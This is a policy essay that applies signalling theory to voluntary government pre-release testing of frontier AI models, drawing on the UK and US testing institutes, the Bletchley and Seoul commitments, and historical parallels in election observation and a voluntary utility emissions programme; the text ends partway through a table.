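# Does Government Testing Still Tell Frontier AI Developers Apart?

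## Who tests AI models for governments, and what developers promised

Pre-deployment access means letting an outside body test an AI model before the public can use it. Since 2023, Britain and the United States have each run a government office that does such testing. The offices concentrate on "frontier" models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Most Western frontier models come from a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

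Companies give government testers access voluntarily, so observers have tended to treat a company's willingness as a sign that it takes safety seriously. How strong a sign it is depends partly on what the companies were already required to do by law or had promised to do.

### The two offices

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It replaced the Frontier AI Taskforce. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

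The US center has had three names in three years. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order from President Biden, and it sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.

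The U.S. center is small. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which would be roughly $80 million. In November 2026 the center had no permanent leader. Its director had lost the job within days of starting in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had lately been reporting informally to a White House office.

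Neither office can compel a developer to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the UK institute relies on the companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. A day after their article appeared, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which puts the lack of statutory powers for model access second on a list of ten gaps in British AI safety law. The committee also noted that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside the UK's jurisdiction, so even a new statute might not reach them easily. The US center does have jurisdiction over the American firms, but its role is to establish "voluntary agreements" with them, and the agreements it has signed since 2024 are voluntary.

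One British bill might change this a little. In October 2026 the government added a clause on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which MPs were still debating in late November. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and penalise those that refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks it does far too little. On his reading, the government could gather information once somebody's loss of control over an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) has caused an incident, and companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Even on Smith's reading, the powers seem to begin only when a power company or data centre already uses a model, which would fall well short of a right to see models before release.

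### What happens in a test

In an ordinary test, a developer lets the testers use a model some time before launch, under a voluntary agreement. Since nobody can force it to, the developer has a good deal of control over how early the testers get access and which version they get. They might receive roughly the model customers will use, or a reduced-safeguard model, which has some or all of its refusals and filters removed so that testers can measure what it can do when it doesn't decline to answer.

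The testers then look for dangerous abilities. The US center's remit includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Testers give the model exercises, such as breaking into a mock computer system or working through problems that somebody making a pathogen would face, and score the results. The UK institute wrote Inspect, software for running such tests, and gives it away. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States.

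Agents are harder to score than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older methods score only the end result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way. There is no standard process yet for testing how safely agents behave in the real world.

The findings go back to the developer, which is probably where a test does the most direct good, because the company can fix a weakness before anyone exploits it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in this way. Outsiders may know that a test took place but nothing about what it found. The US center had stopped publishing its reports by August 2026, and members of Congress were asking why. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that the UK institute was testing Google's newest model,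 Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name every model under evaluation, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

After testing, the developer decides whether to release the model. In 2023, Out-Law News quoted the British government as saying that the institute would not designate any system as "safe" and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Little had changed three years later, when MPs heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A developer can disagree with an alarming report and release the model on schedule. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, with power to delay or prohibit a release.

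A company that accepts a test gives up some staff time, some secrecy and perhaps a few days, but it still decides whether to release the model. Agreeing in advance to be bound by the testers' findings would be a much larger concession, and neither office asks for that.

### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

The first document that people cite as a promise of access is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the second day of the Bletchley summit, 2 November 2023. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union met that day with executives from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

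The statement is weakly worded, and no company promises in it to give anyone a model. The participants "recognised the importance of" collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They "acknowledged" that developers and governments share responsibility for safety, and that tests for harmful capabilities should happen before and after deployment. They ended by expressing a "shared ambition" to put all this into practice.

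The Bletchley text is also unclear about which government should do the testing, and could be read as supporting either Britain or the United States. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations happen for models "developed within their countries", with help from other governments "as appropriate". Under that wording, American models are primarily the responsibility of the United States. But another sentence preserves governments' responsibility to protect their citizens wherever a model is in use, which gives Britain some claim as well.

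Sunak described the result in much stronger terms, calling it a landmark agreement under which governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit with no connection to the US center, quoted him in its newsletter, which argued in 2024 that the companies had not kept their commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* also treated Bletchley as an agreement to open up models for testing, and repeated a Politico report that three developers had yet to provide access.

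Others doubted that there was any commitment to break. Nobody seems to have published a text in which any of the companies promises a test, and press accounts disagree on how many companies made the commitment. Computer Weekly wrote of four developers. According to reports of Sunak's remarks, eight companies agreed to "deepen" the access they already gave the Taskforce. The statement lists ten names, or nine companies if Google and Google DeepMind count as one.

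The companies' published answers to reporters about the missed tests suggest that some agreement existed, because they did not dispute it, which would have been the obvious defence if they thought they had agreed to nothing. Most likely, the companies gave a spoken assurance but nobody settled the details. If so, a developer that later released a model without a British test went against the spirit of Bletchley, and perhaps against something an executive said, but broke no known written commitment. This makes Bletchley hard to use as a baseline, because outsiders can't judge which companies kept their word without knowing what each agreed to.

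### The Seoul commitments

The written version came six months later, on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a follow-up summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, nine of them American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. In February 2025 the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained four more names, which MLex (2025) identified as Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

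AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories promise to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it. Under the first commitment, these assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". Its examples of external evaluators are independent third parties, the companies' home governments, and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate".

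This promise covers what a company does with any results, but does not oblige it to let anyone produce them. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight commitments, and the text does not give that decision to anyone else, so presumably the company decides what is appropriate. In the eighth commitment, signatories agree to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models, so a company that involves no outsiders could keep the commitment by saying so.

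The closest the Seoul text comes to a promise of access is in its preamble, where the companies affirm that they will follow current best practice, including "internal and external red-teaming", which means having people attack a model to find out how it fails. External red-teaming requires giving some outsiders access, but the preamble doesn't mention governments in this connection, and a company could comply by hiring contractors of its own choosing. A signatory could therefore deny both the UK institute and the US center access to all its models without breaching the text.

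The Seoul commitments define a company's "home government" as that of the country where it has its headquarters. That is the United States for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and also for Google, which signed as one company even though its DeepMind laboratory is in London. The commitments therefore give the UK institute no role of its own, although the British government co-hosted the summit. The institute can take part only as a third-party evaluator or as a body that the US government deems appropriate. The second route began to look fragile in September 2026 when, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews.

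Other parts of the commitments are firmer. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set in advance. Anyone can check the promise to publish. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies as of December 2025. All twelve are signatories, which leaves eight of the twenty signatories off the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. Some of these could answer that the commitments cover only frontier models and that they don't build any. The comparison is still possible because the companies promised a particular document by a particular date, and they made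 no promise of that kind about government testing.

By autumn 2026 nearly every leading Western developer had agreed to let the UK institute, the US center or both examine its models before release, though no law and neither summit text required it. Observers can usually learn something about a company from its voluntary choices. But if companies that would make real sacrifices to keep their models safe and companies that would not both agree to testing, their agreement does not help an outsider tell the two apart.

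## How a test that everyone accepts stops telling developers apart

Economists first studied this problem in the job market. An employer can see how much education an applicant has, but not how productive they will be. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked when an employer could infer something about applicants' productivity from their education, even if nobody learned anything useful at college.

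Spence used "index" for something applicants can't change about themselves, such as race, and "signal" for something they can change, usually by spending money, time or effort. In these terms, the country where an AI developer has its headquarters is close to an index, and its decision to let a government test a model is a signal.

Economists now use "type" for the hidden quality that the employer cares about. For AI developers, the type that matters is whether a company is careful, meaning that it would make real sacrifices to keep its models safe, or careless, meaning that it wouldn't. Two types are enough to show how a signal fails, though the division is crude, since people inside a company disagree and a company that is careful in a good year might not be in a bad one.

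### When a signal works

A signal can distinguish better types from worse ones only if the better types find it easier to send. If college were equally hard for everyone, any salary that made it worthwhile for a productive applicant would also make it worthwhile for an unproductive one, and employers would learn nothing from a degree.

Spence's example has two groups of workers, one with a productivity of 1 and the other with 2. Education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker gets 1 without the education and 2 minus the required level with it, so he skips it if the requirement is above 1. A more productive worker has half the cost, so he gets the education if the requirement is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates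 the two groups, and the employer's guess about each worker's productivity is right.

The same labour market can also settle into a state where education is useless as evidence of productivity. Suppose the two groups are equal in size, and the employer pays 1.5, the average productivity, to anyone who meets the education requirement and 1 to anyone who doesn't. Meeting the requirement raises pay by 0.5, so everyone meets it if it is below 0.5. The employer correctly believes that educated workers come from both groups, so nothing prompts a change. Spence concluded that a job requirement can be stable and still convey no information.

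He didn't name these two outcomes, but later economists did. In *Signalling*, Kreps and Sobel (1994) define a separating equilibrium as one in which each type sends a different signal, and a pooling equilibrium as one in which all types send the same signal. (In an equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour, and beliefs fit what people actually do.) There are also cases in between, such as partial pooling, where only some members of the worse type imitate the better type.

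Spence also noted that if education were productive enough relative to its cost, everyone would get a lot of it, and it might stop working as a signal. The similar worry about government testing is that its political benefits could lead every developer to accept it, so that accepting it would no longer tell them apart.

### Costly signals in AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the idea of costly signals to AI. It defined them as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if it fails to follow through. A sender can tie its own hands with a public commitment, such as one to test AI models. It can also take on costs up front, for instance by building testing facilities, or costs that fall due later, such as continuing verification. Some costs can be recovered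 over time, like the cost of designing models that are easier to interpret.

Government testing involves several of these at once. A company that signs an agreement limits its later choices a little, and then has to keep submitting models for testing. If the testers find a weakness, fixing it costs money, although the company may recover some of that by selling a better product.

A CSET case study on companies cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until a competitor had released something similar. Anthropic gave up revenue by waiting, so a company that cared only about revenue would have had good reason not to wait.

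But CSET's definition doesn't require the price to be lower for some senders than for others, as Spence's argument does. If careful and careless companies are equally willing to accept the price, outsiders can't tell them apart, however high it is. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about costs differently from governments. An official might see giving access to an unreleased model as a real sacrifice, while the company sees it as an easy way to please a regulator.

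### A worked example

Suppose that a government offers to test every developer's models. The numbers here are arbitrary, and only their relative sizes matter.

- Half of developers are careful. Outsiders know the proportion but can't tell which developers they are.
- A test costs a careful developer 1 and a careless developer 5.
- A developer gains 4 if outsiders are certain that it is careful, and proportionately less if they are unsure. If they put the probability at b, it gains 4b.
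- Outsiders assume that any developer that refuses is careless, so a refuser gains nothing.
- A developer that grants access also earns K, the net political reward. This is the goodwill it earns by agreeing plus the political cost it avoids by not refusing.

A careless developer might have more to lose from a test than a careful one because it has probably done less testing of its own, so outside testers are more likely to find something embarrassing. It also cares less about the benefits of fixing the problem, so it resents the delay more.

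A developer that refuses access gets 0. A careful developer that grants access gets 4b + K − 1, so it agrees if 4b + K is at least 1. A careless developer that grants access gets 4b + K − 5, so it agrees only if 4b + K is at least 5. In equilibrium, b must also be accurate, so it equals the share of careful developers among those that agree.

Suppose the reward K is small, between 0 and 1. If only careful developers agree to the test, outsiders can be certain that any developer that agrees is careful, so b is 1. A careful developer then gets 4 + K − 1, which is well above zero, so it agrees. A careless developer would get 4 + K − 5, which is below zero, so it refuses. In this separating equilibrium, outsiders can tell each developer's type from its answer.

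When K rises above 1, careless developers start to gain from imitating careful ones. If they all agreed, though, only half of those agreeing would be careful, b would fall to 50%, and a careless developer would get 2 + K − 5, which is below zero until K reaches 3. Until then, some careless developers agree and the rest refuse. This is stable only if the two choices are equally good for them, which requires 4b + K = 5, or b = (5 − K)/4.

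This also determines how many careless developers agree. If a fraction x of them grant access, the group that agrees has x careless developers for every careful one, so b = 1/(1 + x). At K = 2, the first formula gives b = 75%, so x is a third. All the careful developers and a third of the careless ones then grant access, which is two thirds of all developers.

When K is 3 or more, even the least enthusiastic careless developer grants access. Outsiders then see every developer grant access, so their belief about each one stays at 50%, where it was before anyone asked.

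A negative K would mean that granting access is politically harmful, perhaps because a company's own government dislikes the foreign testers. If K is below −3, then 4 + K − 1 is below zero, so a careful developer would lose by agreeing even if outsiders then became certain it was careful. Every developer therefore refuses. Outsiders who know this can't assume that refusers are careless, so their belief that any given developer is careful stays at 50%.

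When K is between −3 and −1, there are two possible outcomes, and outsiders' expectations decide which one happens. If outsiders expect careful developers to agree, careful developers agree. But if everyone refuses, each developer gets 4 × 50% = 2 from its unchanged reputation, and a careful developer that agreed alone could get at most 3 + K, which is no more than 2 in this range.

| Net political reward (K) | Who grants access | Belief that a developer granting access is careful | Belief that a refuser is careful |
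|---|---|---|---|
| Below −3 | Nobody | No cases | 50% |
| −3 to −1 | Careful developers only, or nobody | 100%, if careful developers grant | 0%, or 50% if nobody grants |
| −1 to 1 | Careful developers only | 100% | 0% |
| 1 to 3 | Careful developers and some careless ones | (5 − K)/4 | 0% |
| 3 and above | Everyone | 50% | No cases |

Most real situations probably involve partial pooling, in which all careful developers and some careless ones accept testing. Outsiders then learn much more from a refusal than from an acceptance. If half of all developers are careful and 90% accept, the 10% that refuse are all careless, while a developer that accepts has a 50/90, or about 56%, chance of being careful, which is only slightly above the original 50%.

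Pooling can also occur without any increase in the reward. If a test cost careless developers c instead of 5, they would start to agree when K reached c − 4, and all of them would agree once it reached c − 2. With c = 2, everyone would agree even with no political reward (K = 0). The real c may well be low, because the testers can't stop a release and their findings often stay private.

Outsiders might be slow to notice this, because they rarely get feedback as clear as that of Spence's employer, who learns how productive its workers are and corrects its beliefs. Suppose K has risen to 4 and outsiders still believe that only careful developers agree to tests, which may have been true a few years earlier. Each careless developer then gets 4 + 4 − 5 = 3, instead of the 1 it would get if outsiders' beliefs were accurate.

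### What to make of an unexpected refusal

When every developer grants access, outsiders can't use Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence, to judge one that suddenly refuses. The calculation depends on how often each type of developer refuses, and neither type ever does. In the example, refusers were assumed to be careless. Without some such assumption, outsiders could believe almost anything about a refuser, and what they believe affects which developers agree to grant access.

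Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, found a way to narrow the choice. Spence had not set out his argument explicitly as a game, and according to Noldeke and van Damme (1990), Cho and Kreps were the first to treat it fully as one. Under their rule, which they called the intuitive criterion, outsiders who see a surprising action should rule out any type that would have been worse off taking it even with the most favourable reaction.

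*Refinements of Sequential Equilibrium* (Ray, 2006) describes their best-known example, in which a man who is either a wimp or surly eats breakfast in front of someone who likes to fight wimps. Wimps prefer quiche and surly men prefer beer. In one equilibrium, both types order quiche and nobody fights, because the onlooker would take a beer drinker for a wimp and fight him. But the wimp already gets his favourite breakfast without a fight, so only a surly man could gain by ordering beer. The onlooker should therefore conclude that a beer drinker is surly. Surly men then order beer, and the equilibrium collapses.

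Refusals work the same way. Suppose K is 4 and everyone grants access. A careful developer gets 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. Refusing would get it at most 4, even if outsiders became certain it was careful, so it has no reason to refuse. A careless developer gets 2 + 4 − 5 = 1 and could gain from refusing if outsiders still thought well of it. So outsiders should conclude that a developer that refuses is careless.

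This reasoning holds for K between 3 and 7. Above 7, a careless developer gets more than 4 by agreeing, so neither type could gain by refusing, and the criterion doesn't rule out either one. Ray's notes suggest treating a refusal in such cases as an error, after which any belief is reasonable. A company might instead refuse for a reason the example leaves out, such as a dispute over security or an instruction from another government. A developer that complied with the White House's reported request to withhold models from the UK institute might look careless to someone who hadn't heard of the request.

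The criterion also explains why careful developers can break a general refusal when K is between −1 and 3. If one of them grants access, outsiders can work out that a careless developer could not have gained by doing so.

The intuitive criterion assumes that players can count on what they get in the existing equilibrium, but Kreps and Sobel point out that they cannot if the equilibrium is itself in doubt. Wolitzky (2024) raises another problem in *Signaling Games*, a set of lecture slides. Cho and Kreps justified the criterion by imagining the speech a player might make to explain a surprising move, but if players can make speeches, the analysis should include them. Companies that decline a test do usually give a reason, and outsiders have to decide whether a careless company would have said the same thing.

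What outsiders believe about developers that refuse also affects how many agree. If outsiders kept that belief at 50% after a refusal, refusing would be worth 2, and careless developers would not all agree until K reached 5, instead of 3.

Another difficulty with complete pooling is that people stop checking. Wolitzky describes work on games where observing a signal takes effort, even if only a little. If every developer agreed to tests, outsiders would have no reason to spend time finding out who had agreed, and careless developers could quietly stop, which would make checking worthwhile again. The stable result is that careless developers refuse just often enough to keep people checking. If checking takes very little effort, this is almost the same as complete pooling. But finding out whether a given model had a government test may take a lot of work, since governments don't announce every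 test.

### Deeper access

So far a developer could only accept or refuse testing. In practice it can also choose how much access to give testers, for example by letting them in earlier or supplying a model with reduced safeguards. Suppose deeper access brings no extra political reward but costs a careful developer 1 more and a careless developer 5 more, and that K is 6.

At first, every developer grants only ordinary access. Careful developers get 2 + 6 − 1 = 7 each, and careless ones get 2 + 6 − 5 = 3. A careful developer that granted deeper access could get 4 + 6 − 2 = 8 if outsiders became certain that it was careful. A careless one could get at most 4 + 6 − 10 = 0, so it would lose at least 3. By the reasoning of Cho and Kreps, outsiders should conclude that only a careful developer would grant deeper access, so all the careful developers do.

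Only careless developers now stop at ordinary access, and outsiders can see this. Each gets 0 + 6 − 5 = 1. Refusing or offering deeper access would give them 0, so they stay where they are. Everyone still takes the test, but ordinary access, which used to be uninformative, is now evidence of carelessness.

This depends on outsiders having a good enough chance of finding out how deep the access was. If they have no chance, going deeper costs a careful developer 1 and improves nobody's opinion of it, so in this example nobody does it. If there is some probability that they find out, going deeper raises the developer's expected gain by 4 times that probability, which exceeds the extra cost of 1 when the probability is above a quarter. Real developers might go deeper anyway because they want the testers' findings, a motive the example leaves out.

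The extra cost also has to be the right size. If deeper access always costs careless developers five times as much as careful ones, it separates the two groups only when the careful developers' extra cost is between 0.8 and 4. Below 0.8, careless developers find it worthwhile to imitate careful ones, and above 4, deeper access isn't worthwhile for either group. Spence similarly argued that if workers could buy education only in large lumps, there might be no amount that was worthwhile for one group and too expensive for the other.

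Governments could undo the effect by giving developers an extra political reward for deeper access. The earlier thresholds would then apply again. If the extra reward were below 1, only careful developers would grant deeper access. Between 1 and 3, some careless developers would too. At 3 or above, all developers would, so outsiders would need something deeper still to tell them apart.

The argument is also less clear-cut with more than two types of developer. Wolitzky shows that with three, the intuitive criterion no longer guarantees full separation, because a moderately careful developer that chooses deeper testing can't count on outsiders drawing the most favorable conclusion about it. Stronger criteria restore the result, but they assume more about how outsiders interpret a developer's choices.

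### What the argument assumes

The claim that government testing has stopped telling developers apart needs four things to be true.

- *Nearly all developers accept.* This is necessary but doesn't prove much by itself. If every leading developer happened to be careful, they would all accept as well, and acceptance would be perfectly good evidence. To know that pooling has happened, we need some other reason to think that at least one of the developers accepting tests is careless.
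- *Refusing is expensive.* The political reward has to be large enough to bring in companies that would otherwise say no. It may vary between governments and over time, and some companies depend more than others on public contracts. A developer might accept a test in Washington and refuse one in London in the same month because the two governments could offer or threaten different things. Outsiders would then learn about the governments, and not much about the developer.
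- *Careless developers can afford the test.* If testers could delay a release or publish embarrassing findings, a careless company might prefer the political damage of refusing. With a cost of 9 instead of 5, careless developers would all agree only when K reached 7.
- *Outsiders see only yes or no.* The testers themselves see a good deal more. Kurlat and Scheuer (2017), in *Signaling to Experts*, study markets like this, in which some buyers are better informed than others. A government may know perfectly well which developers hand over models late or argue about every finding, while the public knows only that they have all signed something.

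The example ignores a developer's record over time, which could also be informative. Spence restricted his argument to markets where people signal too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, but there are few leading AI developers, and they release new models often. A careless company might manage one generous test, but it would find it harder to be generous with every model, including the ones it is in a hurry to release.

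### Informing outsiders and making models safer

Wider access for testers can make models safer while telling the public less about which developers are careful. When K is 0.5, only careful developers take the test, so outsiders can tell who is careful, but testers never see the models that probably need testing most. When K is 4, every developer takes the test, so testers also see the careless developers' models, but outsiders can't tell who is careful from who took the test.

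In Spence's example, education doesn't make anyone more productive, so a requirement that everyone meets is a waste. But a government test can find flaws that developers can then fix, whatever their reasons for agreeing to it. Much of this benefit may remain even when every developer agrees, though less of it at careless companies, which by definition won't fix a problem if the fix is expensive.

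Pooling could still do some harm if people misread it. A customer who takes a government test as proof that the developer is careful might rely too much on its model, and legislators might decide that a binding law is unnecessary. Testing also finds flaws, and it's hard to say in general whether that benefit outweighs the harm.

A government that mainly wants safer models should therefore be glad if careless developers feel obliged to accept testing. It could also help outsiders by publishing what kind of access each developer gave, since careful developers could still distinguish themselves by the access they give.

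## Earlier cases: election observers and a voluntary emissions programme

Government testing of AI models only began in 2023, so its history is still too short to tell us much about whether testing becomes uninformative once it is widely accepted. Two other voluntary practices have longer records. Since the 1960s, governments have invited foreigners to observe their elections, and in the 1990s American electricity companies promised the Department of Energy that they would limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Some governments and companies took part without changing their behaviour.

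### How inviting observers became normal

In 1958 Costa Rica and Cuba asked the United Nations and the Organization of American States to observe their elections. Costa Rica's president, José Figueres, was a committed democrat who campaigned against the region's dictators. Cuba's Fulgencio Batista was one of those dictators, and was losing American support while fighting Fidel Castro's rebels. Neither organisation agreed to send an official mission to either country. By 2006, foreign observers were attending more than 80% of the world's national elections. Susan Hyde's *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011) sets out to explain the change.

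Her explanation is a signalling argument like the one in the previous section, with governments in place of AI developers. She divides leaders into true democrats, who don't cheat and who leave office if they lose, and pseudo-democrats, who hold elections but will cheat if they aren't sure of winning. Foreign governments and donors often can't tell which is which. At first no government invited observers, and none was thought less of for it. Then powerful states began to favour democracies in giving aid, trade deals and diplomatic support, cautiously in the early 1960s and openly in the 1980s. Leaders who intended to hold honest elections now invited observers to prove it. They risked little beyond complaints at home about foreign meddling.

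As more honest governments invited election observers, outsiders began to assume that a government that didn't must be hiding something. This gave pseudo-democrats a reason to invite observers too. By the late 1990s, refusing them looked like an admission of fraud. When Iran held a disputed election without foreign observers in 2009, politicians and newspapers in several countries cited their absence as a reason to doubt the result.

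Hyde tested this account on 1,759 elections in 157 countries between 1960 and 2006. Observers attended fewer than five elections a year until the early 1970s, and none from 1973 to 1976. The practice spread through Latin America from the late 1970s, then grew suddenly in Europe and Africa in 1990. It remained least common in North Africa and the Middle East.

Almost all the governments that invited observers before 1989 were American allies. The exceptions were Nicaragua, which changed sides during the Cold War, and three former British colonies: Guyana, Uganda and Zimbabwe. Hyde argues that the United States cared much more about anti-communism than about democracy then, so a government aligned with Moscow had little to gain from proving its elections honest. Between 1989 and 1994, Albania, Bulgaria, Mongolia and Russia all had observers. This change came too quickly for a general improvement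 in leaders' honesty to explain it, and a change in the political reward for inviting observers fits the dates better.

She also predicted that early inviters would be more democratic than the average developing country, and that the gap would close as pseudo-democrats copied them. She says the data support this. But Batista and Figueres made their requests in the same year, so even the first invitations came from both democrats and pseudo-democrats.

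Judith Kelley, another political scientist, gives more of the credit to activists who promoted election observation and pressed governments to accept it. Hyde replies that nearly all the evidence of such campaigning dates from after the Cold War, when the practice had already spread widely. Until 1990 the UN turned down many requests for observers because it thought they would violate countries' sovereignty. Even Jimmy Carter, the former US president who became a well-known election observer, was reluctant until leaders in Haiti and Nicaragua invited him. This dispute affects how much an early invitation reveals, because a leader who volunteers before anyone asks offers better evidence of good intentions than one who gives in to a campaign.

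### Why cheats invited people who might catch them

Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe, Slobodan Milošević of Yugoslavia and Alberto Fujimori of Peru all invited foreign observers. Observers criticised many elections, which suggests that leaders did not invite them only when they planned to hold a clean one. Hyde found that this criticism did not reduce the proportion of elections with observers.

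She argues that both choices were risky for a cheating government, but refusing had become the worse one. A government that refused would certainly look dishonest, while one that invited observers would look dishonest only if they caught the fraud and said so. If the observers had an 80% chance of doing that, a cheat that wanted foreign aid would prefer a 20% chance of keeping its reputation to no chance, provided that the 20% was worth at least the cost of hosting them. Similarly, countries pay agencies to rate their debt even when they expect a mediocre rating, because lenders would think worse of a country with no rating.

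Some cheating governments could lower their risk of being caught. A popular leader might plan to win honestly and falsify the results only if the vote went badly. Others cheated in ways observers were less likely to notice, such as biasing media coverage before the election or training polling officials to make fraud look like incompetence. These tactics take more resources than stuffing ballot boxes, and honest governments don't need them.

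Hyde also used natural and field experiments, in which observers visited places chosen at random or nearly so, and concluded that their presence reduced cheating on election day. This is another way that observers hurt governments that cheat but not honest ones. A critical report could also lead to protests at home, less aid or exclusion from international bodies, but her evidence for this comes mostly from individual countries, and she notes that nobody had yet tested it rigorously across many of them.

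Leaders did not always fit Hyde's two types. In 1991 Zambia's president, Kenneth Kaunda, invited observers to the multiparty elections that ended one-party rule. In the year before the vote, his government arrested opponents and dismissed the editors of the two daily newspapers, and his campaign ran a full-page advertisement accusing the observers of conspiring to overthrow him. He lost and left office peacefully. Hyde doesn't try to classify every leader, because doing so before an election is often impossible. The careful and careless AI developers in the worked example may be just as hard to identify in advance.

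### What still told governments apart

To show that it was democratic, a government had to invite observers and have them endorse the election. Even after most governments were inviting observers, outsiders could learn something from who came, what they could see and what they reported.

Dozens of organisations sent observers, and their standards varied. From the 1980s some built a reputation for professional work and for condemning bad elections. Others invested little in better methods and were unlikely to criticise anyone openly. According to Hyde, pseudo-democrats took advantage of the difference. An outsider therefore learned much less from the presence of observers than from which organisation had sent them. In an extreme case, Saddam Hussein's government announced that it had invited 10,000 foreign observers to Iraq's 1995 election, in which he was the only candidate. It didn't invite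 any particular organisation, and no official delegation went.

Observers also gained more access. Early missions usually sent one or two people to the capital on election day. Later ones expected to travel freely and follow the whole process, from voter registration to the count. Observers also learned to check the official totals by adding up polling station results themselves. As observers improved, cheats relied more on indirect manipulation, such as control of the media.

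Hyde argues that governments kept inviting election observers as observation became stricter because they were expected to. If refusing had been harmless, governments that cheated would have stopped inviting observers once observers became good at catching fraud. But refusing now looked like an admission of fraud, so many of them kept inviting observers and tried harder to hide the cheating. If AI developers behave the same way, governments may be able to ask more of them once nearly all have accepted testing, because withdrawing would be embarrassing.

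Countries refused observers for different reasons. After 2000, 14 countries that were not established democracies refused them at every election. Some, such as Laos and North Korea, held elections so obviously rigged that observers could have added nothing. Egypt received foreign support for strategic reasons, so it had less to lose by refusing. Iran and Malaysia were willing to do without Western approval. In the terms of the worked example, the net political reward was low for Egypt, Iran and Malaysia, so their refusals were weaker evidence of cheating than a refusal from a country that badly needed Western aid.

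Honest governments sometimes refused observers too. Before Jamaica's 1997 election its prime minister, Percival Patterson, said that inviting observers would suggest, wrongly, that the country couldn't run its own elections. He later relented and invited the Carter Center. For years nobody expected established democracies in Western Europe and North America to invite observers, because nobody doubted their elections. Several have invited them since 2002, partly in response to complaints of hypocrisy from governments such as Russia's.

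### The electricity companies

The second case has a better measure of what participants went on to do. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) studies Climate Challenge, a programme that the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry set up in the mid-1990s. The Clinton administration was considering limits on greenhouse gases, and the industry hoped that a successful voluntary programme would make such limits unnecessary. Each company that joined set its own goals for 2000 and reported its progress annually. It faced no penalty for missing its goals and could leave at any time.

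The study covered 132 large investor-owned companies, which generated 61% of the electricity produced by American utilities between 1995 and 2000. Of these, 62 signed in March 1995 at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore, who had helped negotiate the terms. Another 21 joined between the end of 1995 and 1998, and 49 never joined.

Simply comparing the three groups could have been misleading, because whatever made a company join might also have made it cut emissions. The study therefore first estimated how likely each company was to join early, join late or stay out, using factors such as its size, its earlier spending on pollution controls and how its state's members of Congress voted on environmental issues. It then tested whether those probabilities helped to explain the company's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000, after allowing for its fuel, the age of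 its plants, mergers and other influences.

| Group | Companies | Spending on air pollution controls before joining | Emissions per unit of electricity, 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
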